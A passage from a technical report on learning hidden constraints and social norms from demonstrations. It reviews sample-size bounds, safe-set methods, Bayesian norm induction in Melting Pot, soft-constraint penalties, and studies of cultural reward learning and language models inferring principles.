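The lemma seems slightly wrong in its details. The employees have three actions, but two employees were enough because each one's shares of days must add up to one. Both were at the edge of the map, which did no harm. For a grid with 100 cells and four moves, the lemma requires 400 experts. But only the split between the four moves is free in each cell, so 300 could be enough to locate the limit, provided that their behaviour differs in enough independent directions. Ruling out mixtures doesn't ensure this, since no corner of a square is a mixture of the other three, yet all four lie in one plane. Potential shaping leaves some of the costs undetermined however many experts there are,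 but this matters only if the environment changes.

Whichever count is right, few observers will have hundreds of suitable experts. An observer who can ask for particular demonstrations may need fewer. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* describes a method that samples several constraints that are plausible given the demonstrations so far, and uses them to generate informative new demonstrations. For example, an observer who had seen only Anna could look for someone like Ben, for whom the two remaining rules predict different choices.

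### Doing well on most tasks

Kim and colleagues consider full recovery too ambitious a goal, because it requires knowing the constraint even in places where the learner will never want to go. They therefore offer a weaker condition. Suppose that tasks come at random from some fixed distribution, and the learner chooses among a finite set $\mathcal{F}$ of candidate constraints. To estimate how well every candidate does on average, to within $\varepsilon$ and with probability at least $1 - \delta$, it is enough to see

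$$K \ge O\!\left(\frac{(2T)^2}{\varepsilon^2} \log \frac{|\mathcal{F}|}{\delta}\right)$$

tasks. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, and the learner wants 95% confidence and an error of at most a tenth of the task's length. With a thousand candidates, the formula in their proof gives about 2,100 tasks. With a million candidates, it gives about 3,500. A much richer set of possible rules therefore requires only moderately more tasks.

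With that many tasks and enough rounds of the game, at least one candidate constraint leads to policies that are nearly as safe and rewarding as the experts', averaged over new tasks from the same distribution. This result also assumes that the experts incur no cost on average under the true constraint and that, for each candidate, some policy satisfies it. These assumptions let the learner use a cost limit of zero on a new task, where it has no expert to copy a limit from.

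The formula accounts for the number of tasks but assumes that the experts' behaviour on each is known exactly. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this ignores the errors from having only a few recordings of each expert. A good average result can also hide a bad result on a rare task. For example, a household robot might do well overall but break plates the one time a year it is asked to move the cupboard.

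### Ten routes through a maze

The experiments used far fewer tasks than the formula suggests. In the main experiment, a simulated four-legged robot crossed a maze whose walls it could walk through, at a cost of 1 for each step inside them. Each of the ten tasks had a different goal along the maze's right-hand side, and each expert provided 20 recorded runs.

When Kim and colleagues trained a network on one task, it inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten routes. Training ten separate networks and combining their answers didn't help, whether the researchers averaged the scores for each cell or took the highest. If nine networks score a cell as forbidden because their experts never went there, the tenth expert's visit barely changes the average and doesn't change the maximum. A single network trained on all ten tasks recovered approximately the right walls,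 and the learner matched the experts' reward and safety after one round.

This is good evidence that data from different tasks should inform one shared constraint. It is weaker evidence about new tasks, since the learner had expert data for all ten goals used to compare it with the experts.

One task can be enough if the set of candidate constraints is simple enough. Kim and colleagues gave the same kind of robot a speed limit of 0.75 in one experiment and a straight boundary on the floor in another. They specified which quantity the constraint depended on and allowed only linear rules. After ten rounds, the learner's error was 0.006 for speed and less than 0.001 for position. When they added random noise to the experts' actions, the learner no longer recovered the exact rules, but it still achieved higher reward than the experts and was just as safe.

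More tasks can't correct a wrong assumption about what the experts want. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* builds on this method, replacing the reward with a controller that the expert is assumed to follow whenever doing so is safe. If the expert departs from that controller for some other reason, the learner forbids some safe states that the expert didn't visit. Similarly, if a walker avoided alleys because she disliked them, an observer who thought she cared only about time would infer that they were forbidden, wherever she was going.

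### Trusting only mixtures of safe behaviour

Lindner and colleagues avoid this problem by not using rewards at all. Their method assumes that every demonstration is safe and relies on the fact that mixtures of safe behaviour are also safe. If two policies have occupancies $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ and both respect the limit $\epsilon$, then for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1

$$\langle \alpha \rho_1 + (1 - \alpha)\rho_2,\ c \rangle = \alpha \langle \rho_1, c \rangle + (1 - \alpha) \langle \rho_2, c \rangle \le \epsilon.$$

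The learner doesn't need to know $c$, $\epsilon$ or how many such limits there are. Someone who copies Anna in some weeks and Ben in others will spend equal numbers of days at home and at the office on average, so she can't break the rule. (A mixture means sometimes doing one thing and sometimes the other. Walking halfway between two paths that pass either side of a pond is not a mixture of them.)

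On the map of the three workplaces, Anna's and Ben's choices give the learner a line segment. If a third employee, Cleo, goes to the office every day, the three choices form a triangle. This triangle happens to contain everything the rule permits, so the learner now knows the whole safe set, though not why the three employees chose as they did.

Without further assumptions, nobody can guarantee that a behaviour outside such a set is safe, because some linear limit would permit every demonstration and forbid that behaviour. Lindner and colleagues' method therefore forbids a great deal, as the trivial constraint does, but unlike that constraint it permits new combinations of what the demonstrators did.

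Kim and colleagues object that a learner that can only replay what experts did can't generalize meaningfully and might do extremely badly on a new task. The example supports this objection. Suppose the learner has seen only Anna and Ben, and its new task rewards only days at the office. Its best mixture is to copy Anna, which earns half of what the rule allows. Adding Cleo's demonstration would remove this loss.

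The seriousness of the objection depends on how the learner describes behaviour. Lindner and colleagues can apply their argument to average features, such as speed and distance from other cars, if the limits depend only on those averages. A car can then drive straight across a junction after watching others turn left and right, as long as its average features are a mixture of theirs. Their learner did this safely in the driving simulator. The method therefore generalizes further than Kim and colleagues' description suggests, but someone has to choose the right features first. If they leave out the distance to pedestrians, the guarantee doesn't cover limits on that distance.

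Lindner and colleagues prove that if the demonstrators are close to optimal, the learner's set converges to the true safe set, so the learner eventually loses nothing by staying inside it. A perfect optimizer usually ends up at a corner of the safe set, and the learner has to see every corner to recover the whole set, so the speed of convergence depends on the number of corners. If there were 20 corners and each new task was equally likely to lead to any of them, this would take 72 demonstrations on average. Realistic problems can have many more corners, and some may be the best choice only for very unusual goals.

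### Demonstrators with different goals

Several people with different tastes can provide the same variety as one person with different tasks. Anna and Ben did, although the observer had to know what each of them valued. Shah and colleagues try to infer the tastes and the shared constraint together, from recordings that don't say who made them. They assume that there are $K$ types of demonstrator. If a share $q_k$ of the recordings comes from type $k$, whose reward is $R_k$, then a permitted path $\xi$ has probability

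$$P(\xi) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k\, \frac{e^{R_k(\xi)}}{Z_k(C)},$$

where $Z_k(C)$ adds up $e^{R_k}$ over all the paths that the constraint $C$ permits. This is the maximum-entropy model with one term for each type. The algorithm, Multi-Objective Constraint Inference, repeats three steps:

1. Estimate how likely it is that each recording came from each type.
2. Update each type's share and reward, giving more weight to the recordings that probably belong to it.
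3. Add bans by Scobee and Sastry's greedy search, judging each one by how likely it makes all the recordings together.

On a grid of 25 cells, the algorithm's average squared error was 0.027, equivalent to getting less than one cell wrong. The two earlier methods, which both take the reward as known, had errors of 0.25 and 0.36, or about six and nine cells. The algorithm took 0.7 seconds, compared with 0.3 and 8.9 seconds for the earlier methods.

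Dividing the demonstrators into types explains very little of this improvement. In an appendix, Shah and colleagues report running their algorithm on 50 random sets of recordings from two types of agent, once with $K = 2$ and once with $K = 1$, which treats all the agents as having the same tastes.

| | One type | Two types |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error | 0.027 | 0.023 |
| Share of marked cells that were really forbidden | 86% | 87% |
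| Share of forbidden cells that it marked | 94% | 96% |

The errors varied from one set to another by more than 0.03, so a difference of 0.004 means little. The advantage over the older methods probably comes from estimating a reward at all, instead of relying on a fixed one. Separate types might matter more if the demonstrators' goals conflicted more.

The test also does not show whether the algorithm can distinguish a ban from a shared dislike, because both types of simulated agent disliked water and were also unable to enter it. If everyone in the sample dislikes something, adding more people like them won't show whether it is also forbidden. The algorithm handles only absolute bans, and the user has to supply the number of types, which is rarely known for real people.

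### What the sample-size bounds count

Even unlimited data about one expert on one task usually leaves several constraints that fit. Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, therefore try to learn the whole *feasible cost set*, which contains the cost functions that would make the expert's behaviour optimal while forbidding as little as possible. The set depends on each action's *advantage*, the extra reward the agent would get by taking that action once and then going back to the expert's policy:

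- If the expert takes an action, the action must not cost more than the expert's usual behaviour in that state.
- If the expert avoids an action with a positive advantage, it must cost more.
- If the expert avoids an action that has no advantage, nothing needs to forbid it, so the set treats it as permitted.

The last rule is the opposite of the trivial constraint and causes the opposite error. On two of the four grids that Yue and colleagues tested, the learner missed forbidden cells that the expert had no reason to enter.

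Their learner explores an environment whose workings it doesn't know. For each move, it observes where the move leads and what the expert would do in that state. With $|\mathcal{S}|$ states, $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions and discount factor $\gamma$, the number of moves it needs is at most about

$$\frac{\sigma^2\, |\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|}{(1 - \gamma)^2\, \varepsilon^2},$$

leaving out logarithms. Here $\varepsilon$ is the error allowed in the estimated costs, and $\sigma$ is larger when the smallest nonzero advantage is smaller. A forbidden shortcut that saves only a second is hard to detect, because a slight error about where it leads could hide the saving. The bound also rises steeply for agents that plan far ahead. Because $\sigma$ itself depends on $\gamma$, raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the bound about a million times larger.

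Yue and colleagues assume that the reward is known, that there are finitely many states and actions, and that the constraint is either hard or obeyed by an expert who never acts at random. Under those assumptions, the bound gives an amount of exploration that is enough to map the set of explanations. Choosing among them takes other tasks or other experts. They give no lower bound, so much less exploration might be enough. One of their two methods explores only policies that could still be optimal, and it learned from fewer samples than the five alternatives they compared it with.

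Economists have similar results for preferences. In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2019) study an experimenter who repeatedly asks someone to choose between two options. Their version of the trivial constraint is indifference between all options, which is consistent with any choices. They exclude it by requiring preferences to be *locally strict*, which means that if $x$ is at least as good as $y$, then some option very close to $x$ must be strictly better than some option very close to $y$.

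The collection of candidate preferences must also be closed, so that a series of candidates can't drift towards total indifference. Finally, the questions must eventually come close to every possible option and compare every pair of options the experimenter uses. Under these conditions, any preference chosen to fit the answers so far converges to the true one as the experiment grows. If the person makes mistakes, the experimenter can choose the preference that contradicts the fewest answers. That choice also converges to the true preference, as long as the questions are random and the person is more likely to follow her preference than to go against it.

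Recovering a utility function takes more care, because many functions represent the same preference. *Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) gives an example in which every estimated utility represents the right preference, but the estimates flatten out towards a constant, which represents indifference between all options. The paper avoids this by fixing the scale of the utility function. For example, the utility of a bundle of goods can be defined as the amount $u$ such that the person would be equally happy with $u$ of every good.

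These bounds measure error in different ways, so we can't compare their sizes directly, but we can compare what they count and how quickly they grow.

| Result | What it counts | What it estimates | Increase in the bound when the error is halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | tasks | how well each candidate constraint does on average | 4 times |
| Yue and colleagues | moves, with the expert's action at each state | the set of costs that explain one expert | 4 times |
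| Chambers and colleagues, lotteries over three prizes | choices between two lotteries | a preference | 65,536 times |
| Chambers and colleagues, bundles of three goods | choices between two bundles | a utility function | 64 times |

The last two rows assume that the chance of a correct choice stays clearly above one half even when the options are nearly equal, and the last also assumes that utility never changes too abruptly. All four figures would be enough even in the worst case. The figure for lotteries is so large that it is more useful as proof that some finite experiment works than as a guide to how many questions to ask.

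The economic results also assume that both options in each question are available. A ban breaks this assumption, and asking more questions can't fix that. The person refuses every option just inside a forbidden region, but she may find her favourite just outside it. Her choices then look like a preference that jumps at the boundary, and these theorems cover only continuous preferences. The theorems are more useful for measuring what someone wants where the rule doesn't apply, such as in the diner's own kitchen. The observer could then use that preference as the nominal reward when he watches her at someone else's table.

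## Learning human norms from what people do

An observer at someone else's table wants to learn a norm. So far, this report has treated a hidden constraint as something the agent never breaks, apart from occasional slips. Real norms fit this description poorly, because people break them, sometimes every day, and there are many things people never do even though no norm forbids them.

### A habit and a norm

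An observer who infers norms from how regular behaviour is can get them backwards. Suppose everyone in a tenth-floor office takes the lift. They are also supposed to wash their own mugs, but on a typical day four in ten leave theirs in the sink. The observer would wrongly conclude that taking the lift is a norm and washing up is a matter of taste.

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, describe moral norms as ways of acting, and general states of affairs, to which society expects its members to conform. "Expect" can mean to predict, as when office workers expect their colleagues to take the lift, or to demand, as when they expect their colleagues to wash their mugs and will hold it against anyone who doesn't.

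| | Taking the lift | Washing your own mug |
|---|---|---|
| How many people do it | all of them | six in ten |
| What colleagues think | others will do it | others ought to do it |
| What happens when someone doesn't | someone may ask why | someone complains or puts up a note |
| What counts as an exception | nobody needs one | a fire alarm, an urgent call |
| A case that has never come up | if the lift slowed down, people would walk and nobody would mind | if a visitor left six dirty mugs, people would object |

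Excuses are good evidence of a norm, because people don't have to excuse themselves for breaking a mere habit, such as by taking the stairs when everyone else takes the lift. The hardest norms to recognise are those that everyone keeps, because they produce no excuses or complaints. If nobody in the office has ever opened a colleague's payslip, the record looks just like the record of everyone taking the lift. The difference is in what people would think of someone who opened a payslip or took the stairs.

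A norm against leaving mugs in the sink applies even to the people who do it, and a robot working in the kitchen would need to learn it. But the norm isn't a hidden constraint for those people, since leaving a mug there is still an option for them.

### Assuming that others mostly comply

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built a learner that infers a group's norms from its members' behaviour. They designed it to assume that the other members share a set of norms and mostly follow them while pursuing their own interests, but they didn't specify the norms in advance.

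They tested it in a version of Melting Pot, DeepMind's simulator for groups of agents. The agents earn reward by eating apples, which grow back faster when there are other apples around them and more slowly when a nearby river is dirty. Each agent has its own territory, and its appearance marks it as a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian". The learner works as follows:

1. It starts with a list of 68 candidate rules. A prohibition names an action and a result that the action must not have, such as stepping onto a cell that holds an apple on someone else's land. An obligation names a trigger, a goal and a deadline, such as "if the river is more than 30% dirty and you are a cleaner, clean it within 20 steps".
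2. It gives each rule a 5% chance of being a norm that everyone follows nearly all the time. If $\nu$ is 1 when an agent violates the rule and 0 otherwise, this means that, over $M$ agents and $H$ steps,

$$\frac{1}{HM}\sum_{t,j}\left(1 - \nu(h_j^t)\right) \ge 1 - \epsilon,$$

where $h_j^t$ is what agent $j$ has done up to step $t$.

3. It works out what the others would probably do if the rule were in force, by planning on their behalf with a cost for breaking it. Better actions are more likely, as in the logit model.
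4. When it sees an action $a$, it updates its belief in each rule by Bayes' rule, $P(\nu \mid a) \propto \pi(a \mid \nu)\,P(\nu)$.
5. Once its belief in a rule reaches 95%, it follows the rule itself.

The third step requires the learner to assume what the others want and how they plan. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't establish these.

To see how the updating works in a simplified case, suppose an agent is next to an apple on someone else's land. The apple is worth 1, breaking the rule subtracts 1, and nothing else matters.

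| What the agent does | Chance without the rule | Chance with the rule | Effect on the odds that the rule exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the apple | 73% | 50% | multiplied by 0.68 |
| Leaves the apple | 27% | 50% | multiplied by 1.86 |

The learner starts with odds of 1 to 19 that the rule exists. After it has seen ten apples left alone, its belief in the rule is 96%. If someone then takes an apple, its belief drops to just below 95%, and one more apple left alone raises it again. Scobee and Sastry's greedy algorithm would instead eliminate the rule after a single violation. The learner would become convinced of this rule even if the agents took half of the apples, because without the rule they would have taken 73%. So it can learn a norm that people often break, as long as they break it less often than they would out of self-interest alone.

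The lift is harder to interpret correctly. Suppose taking it is 3 points better than taking the stairs. The model then predicts that people will take the lift 95.3% of the time if there is no rule, and 98.2% of the time if a rule against the stairs adds a penalty of 1 point. Each ride multiplies the odds of such a rule by just 1.03. But if nobody ever takes the stairs, the learner will be 95% sure after 194 rides that they are forbidden, even if they aren't. It makes this mistake because people choose the better option more consistently than the model predicts, and more rides strengthen the false belief.

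### What it learned in Melting Pot

In the main experiment, one learner watched three experienced agents for 300 steps. The experienced agents followed two prohibitions about picking apples and three obligations about cleaning the river and paying for the work. The table gives averages over 13 runs.

| Steps seen | Share of the five norms that it had accepted | Share of the rules it had accepted that were real norms |
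|---|---|---|
| 75 | 25% | 47% |
| 150 | 57% | 43% |
| 225 | 79% | 34% |
| 300 | 83% | 32% |

By the end, the learner had found about four of the five norms, along with roughly nine rules that weren't among them. When the experienced agents followed only one norm, it again accepted about nine false rules. Earlier methods that learn habits by trial and error needed millions of steps, but the comparison is uneven because this learner could predict the results of actions and was given a short list of rules that included the right ones.

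Some of the false rules were harmless. If cleaners must clean the river when it is more than 30% dirty, they must also clean it when it is more than 40% dirty, and the learner often accepted both. It evaluated each rule as if it were the only one, so it didn't account for the fact that the first rule already explained the behaviour.

Other mistakes were more serious. The learner often inferred a rule against moving when the river is more than 55% dirty. The river almost never got that dirty because the cleaners kept it clean, so the learner had no examples of anyone moving in those conditions. An agent that obeyed this rule would stand still when the river most needed cleaning.

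The learner also missed a real norm. After 300 steps, it was on average only 40% confident that farmers had to pay cleaners. Farmers had to chase cleaners to pay them, and often failed to catch up. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan think the learner took these failures as evidence against the rule. A person watching would probably have noticed that the farmers were trying to pay.

### How compliance keeps a norm going

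When the learner begins to follow a rule, its behaviour becomes evidence of the rule for anyone watching. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested whether norms could survive this way by simulating six agents with limited lifespans. Three experienced agents supplied the norms at the start. When an agent died, a newcomer that knew none of the norms replaced it.

The group retained a prohibition on overpicking apples even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but forgot its obligations even when they lived for 600. Everyone had to obey the prohibition, so a newcomer could learn it from five other agents. Obligations depended on an agent's role, which only one other agent shared. Every ten steps, these agents also chose at random which rules to follow, with probabilities based on how strongly they believed in each one. An agent could therefore abandon a job halfway through, leaving less evidence for the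 others.

In another experiment, three learners started with no norms and no experienced agents to copy. They came to agree on some norms without punishments. Many of these norms served no purpose. In about six of the 13 runs, the group adopted a rule against moving while facing east.

A rule like this can spread without anyone intending it. Suppose one agent happens to try it out. The others see the agent pass up moves that would have benefited it, so they become more confident that the rule exists. They then follow it more often, which the first agent takes as evidence for the rule. Each learner makes this worse by assuming that the others already know the norms for certain, and so mistakes their guesses for knowledge.

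Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan attribute this to the fixed penalty that their agents attach to breaking any rule they believe in. They expect that agents would settle on more useful rules if they considered which ones were worth following. They also cite research suggesting that pointless rules can help keep a system of norms stable. But the same process could cause trouble if many machines learned from one another in the same workplace, because each would follow what it took to be the local custom, even though the people there might never have wanted it.

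### When people break the rule

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner estimates whether a rule exists but uses a fixed penalty for breaking it. In *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022) estimate the size of the penalty. They are interested in cases such as a driver who breaks the speed limit in an emergency. Their method sets a penalty for each forbidden place, move or type of ground, subtracts it from the nominal reward, and adjusts the penalties until the model breaks each rule as often as the demonstrators do.

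In the apple example, an agent that follows no rule takes 73% of the apples. The estimated penalty is 1 if the demonstrators take 50%, and about 2.4 if they take 20%. Violations reduce the estimate but don't rule out a penalty.

The researchers then convert each penalty $k$ into a probability that the thing is forbidden:

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(k - \sigma)/\sigma}},$$

where $\sigma$ measures how much rewards vary in that environment. A penalty of $2\sigma$ gives a probability of 73%, while no penalty at all still gives 27%. This makes it easier to compare environments whose rewards are on different scales, but it isn't really a measure of confidence. Everyone in the office knows the norm about mugs, yet people often break it, so its penalty is small and the formula would give it a low probability.

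On simulated grids, the method rarely inferred rules that didn't exist, even when 10% of moves went in a random direction. An agent that started with penalties learned on one grid also learned faster and earned more reward on a grid with a different layout than an agent that started from scratch. The researchers reported only false rules, not missed ones, because a constraint that doesn't affect behaviour can't be inferred from it.

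These tests of imperfect compliance were undemanding. The penalty was 50 for breaking a rule and 4 for an ordinary move, so breaking a rule was worthwhile only if it saved more than 12 moves. That would seldom happen on a grid of 81 cells, so most of the violations were probably accidents.

An earlier version of the work, Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021), in *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, goes on to ask how people weigh a rule against a goal. It uses a psychological model in which a person's attention moves at random between the two, and her preferences build up until she decides. One reason for using this model is that people tend to favour compromises. Suppose an agent has three actions:

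| | Chance if it cares only about the goal | Chance if it cares only about the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Break the rule | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Compromise | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Keep the rule | 1/6 | 1/2 |

Any weighted average of the two columns gives the compromise a probability of 1/3. The other two actions share the remaining 2/3, so the compromise can never be more likely than both of them. The psychological model can make the compromise the most likely choice.

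In simulations, agents that used this model reached the goal in fewer steps and broke fewer rules than agents that used a weighted average. However, the demonstrations came from programs, and the researchers hadn't yet compared any of the agents with people, though they planned to. Their claim that the trade-offs are human-like therefore depends on earlier psychological research.

A learner that models a norm as a penalty also assumes that anyone who violates the norm expected the benefit to outweigh the penalty. If a driver speeds to get a badly injured passenger to hospital, most people would say she did nothing wrong, because the norm has an exception for emergencies. If she speeds because she is late for a film, they would say she broke it. The learner could fit both cases by assuming she had a lot to gain, without ever learning that people blame her in only one.

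### Learning from two groups of people

Most of the demonstrators so far have been programs. *Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead used data from 300 American adults, 190 of whom identified as White and 110 as Latino. Each played a cooking game in which two chefs make onion soup in neighbouring kitchens. The participant's onions were close to the stove, while the other chef, really a computer program, had to walk much further for each one and kept asking for help. The participant could help by leaving an onion on a counter between the kitchens, but this took time away from making their own soup.

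In the first round, Latino participants gave away an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, compared with 0.14 for White participants. Oliveira and colleagues then used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward from each group's play. On a scale where getting an onion into one's own pot is worth 1, the other chef having an onion was worth 0.27 in the Latino group and 0.08 in the White group.

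The difference carried over to new situations. In six new kitchen layouts, the reward learned from the Latino group always favoured sharing more strongly than the one learned from the White group. The researchers also used the two rewards in a game about giving money to a poorer player, and the agent with the Latino group's reward donated more often. This transfer depended on the researchers' decision to treat onions in the kitchen game as equivalent to money in the donation game. They didn't ask people to play the donation game, so we don't know whether the two groups would have differed in the same way.

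The results show that the method can pick up an average difference between groups, but they are weaker evidence that the difference is cultural. Women made up 78% of the White group and 52% of the Latino group, and Oliveira and colleagues note that gender and political views may also have influenced sharing. The difference between the groups' averages was also less than half the standard deviation within either group, so an agent that assumed someone was typical of their group would often be wrong about them.

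We also can't tell from the study whether sharing was a norm for either group. The researchers measured what people did but not what they believed, so we don't know whether players thought they ought to share or would have thought badly of someone who didn't. Some may simply have enjoyed helping. Players who shared also gave up only points, since everyone received the same payment.

A later round suggests that how much people shared also depended on whether they had been helped. Participants swapped kitchens and played with a program that either gave them onions or didn't. When they returned to the easier kitchen, those who had received help shared significantly more than before, while the others shared about as much as they had at first. The learned rewards came only from the first round, and a fixed value for the other chef's onions can't represent a rule such as "help people more if someone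 has helped you".

### From dollars to medicine

A language model can put the norm it infers into words. Fränken, Kwok and colleagues (2023), in *Social Contract AI*, tried this with an early version of GPT-4 and the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide something and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. The players it observed were also language models, with instructions such as "be selfish when making offers". GPT-4 read a record of their games and wrote a general principle describing their behaviour. A separate copy, which hadn't seen the record, then played by that principle.

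When all the players followed the same instruction, the assistant's offers closely matched theirs after one revision of its principle. When 80% of the players were selfish and 20% were generous, the assistant became selfish in about 80% of the simulations and generous in the rest. It learned more slowly when the players' tone didn't match their offers, for example if they gave everything away while insulting the other player.

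The principle didn't carry over well to new goods. An assistant that had learned to be selfish with dollars became much more generous when it divided grams of medicine, because it fell back on the attitude the researchers had given it beforehand. In a separate run where the researchers asked it to explain its offers, it gave away 22 of 33 litres of baby formula and said that formula matters for infants' wellbeing.

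Fränken and colleagues count this as a failure to generalize, which is right if the aim is to copy players who are selfish with everything. But real people who bargain hard over money might well share medicine, and games about dollars can't show whether they would. The assistant had to fill this gap with an assumption it already had. The model is more than three years old, so the experiment illustrates this problem better than it shows how current systems behave.

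A related question in training language models is whether they learn more from examples of good behaviour or from the reasons for it. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found that training older Claude models on cases similar to a test improved their scores on that test but not their results in separate audits. Training them to advise people on ethical dilemmas, or training them on documents that explained Anthropic's principles, carried over better to situations unlike the training. The study doesn't examine norm inference, because Anthropic had already decided which principles it wanted the models to follow.

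### What behaviour alone leaves out

Arnold and colleagues argue that inverse reinforcement learning alone can't teach a machine to follow norms. Part of their argument is mathematical. They describe a small environment with two norms about what must happen next, similar to the following example.

A museum guard walks back and forth between an east gallery and a west gallery through a hall that connects them. When he enters the hall from one gallery, he must go on to the other, so what he should do there depends on where he has just been. A standard reward depends only on the current state and action. For any such reward, at least one optimal policy always takes the same action in the same state, so it would always send him the same way from the hall.

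Arnold and colleagues say that any policy of this kind breaks the norms half the time. In fact, half is the best that it can do. If the guard turns west with probability $x$ each time he is in the hall, the chance that he came from the west is also $x$ in the long run, so he turns back with probability

$$x^2 + (1 - x)^2,$$

which is never less than 1/2. If he always turns west, he goes back to the west gallery every time after his first crossing.

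The obvious solution is to include the last gallery he visited in the state, but someone has to know that this is the part of his past that matters. If the state includes everything he has ever done, no state occurs twice, and the learner can't apply what it saw on one occasion to another.

The rest of their argument concerns what people want to know about an action besides whether it follows the usual pattern. Two people who respond differently to someone in pain, one by calling a nurse and the other by holding the person's hand, may be following the same norm. A robot asked why it is standing in a queue could answer "I have seen people do this", "I want a ticket" or "this is how queues work". A machine that has learned only a reward has no separate record of the norm to refer to, or to correct if it is wrong. People also judge an action by its alternatives, including what the agent would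 have done in different circumstances, but demonstrations show only what the agent did in the circumstances that occurred.

Arnold and colleagues also point out that a learner will copy bad behaviour. In their example, a shopper can buy a trinket for 30 that is worth 60 to her, or steal it and risk a fine of 100. With a 10% chance of being caught, stealing is worth 50 on average and buying is worth 30. A learner that watched shoppers who always chose the more profitable option would see only theft. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner couldn't find the norm either, because these shoppers act as people would if there were no norm.

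### Explicit rules

Arnold and colleagues recommend that machines represent norms as explicit rules and pursue their other goals within them. This answers the mathematical part of the objection, because a rule can refer to the past. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's obligations, for example, include a trigger and a deadline, and the method of Cho and colleagues infers rules about order from demonstrations. The guard example is therefore a problem for rewards that depend only on the present, but not for learning from behaviour in general.

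Writing a rule down doesn't make it a norm. In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little built a learner that uses simple rules to classify actions in a simulated supermarket. If every demonstrator who reaches a certain spot does the same thing there, the learner treats that action as obligatory. If they do different things, it treats each of those actions as permitted. It treats everything else as forbidden.

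From 1,000 demonstrations of fetching a shopping basket, the learner inferred an obligatory action at 278 of the 349 locations where the agent had a choice. Restricted to the demonstrated actions, it could fetch the basket almost every time from the start of training, and it never broke the supermarket's real norms, such as not bumping into other shoppers. But the demonstrator turned left at a particular shelf because that was the quickest way to the basket, not because a norm required it. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an action their learner infers to be obligatory may just be the best one available.

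A second algorithm searches for more general rules by comparing demonstrations of whole shopping trips. From two trips, it inferred that a shopper must get a basket, put something in it, pay and leave. Paying is a real norm, while getting a basket is only a convenience, but the algorithm can't distinguish them because both shoppers did both. A demonstration of someone carrying a single carton of milk to the till and paying for it could lead the algorithm to drop the rule about baskets, but a demonstration of theft would likewise lead it to drop the rule about paying.

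### Complaints and questions

One way to distinguish a norm from a convenience is to watch how people react when someone departs from the usual behaviour. Nobody complains when a shopper doesn't use a basket, but the staff will stop one who doesn't pay. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan point out that a punishment is evidence that a norm exists as well as a reason to follow it. Their framework allows for punishments, but their experiments don't include any.

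Complaints could be much stronger evidence than compliance. Suppose a dirty mug in the sink leads to a complaint 30% of the time if there is a norm, and 1% of the time if there isn't. A learner that starts out 5% sure the norm exists would be 98% sure after two complaints. In the earlier example, it took 194 lift rides to reach 95% confidence in a norm that didn't exist. Each dirty mug that nobody complains about counts slightly against the norm, so the learner would need to know roughly how often people speak up.

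Evidence from complaints is most plentiful when people often break a norm and others object. If everyone keeps the norm, there is nothing to complain about, and the learner is in the same position as the observer who wonders about the payslips. Complaints may also be rare because people are afraid of the person who breaks the norm, or because they have given up. And people sometimes complain about things that annoy them but break no norm.

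A machine could also ask people what their norms are. Arnold and colleagues see this as an advantage of explicit rules, since existing methods can translate spoken instructions into the same logical form. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest using language models to estimate in advance which norms are likely, so that a learner wouldn't take a rule against facing east as seriously as one against theft, but they haven't tested this. The estimates would depend on the model's training text and could be wrong for the people the machine works with.

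The observer can ask about cases that have never come up, such as whether anyone would mind if he took the stairs or opened a payslip. Nearly everyone in the office might say that people should wash their own mugs, including some of those who don't. Their answers would be good evidence of the norm, even if they poorly predicted how many mugs will be in the sink tomorrow. People are less reliable about exceptions, because they often don't think of one until they need it. For example, they may not mention that a mug can be left unwashed during a fire alarm, so a robot that had asked about mugs on its first day might have to ask again when the alarm went off.
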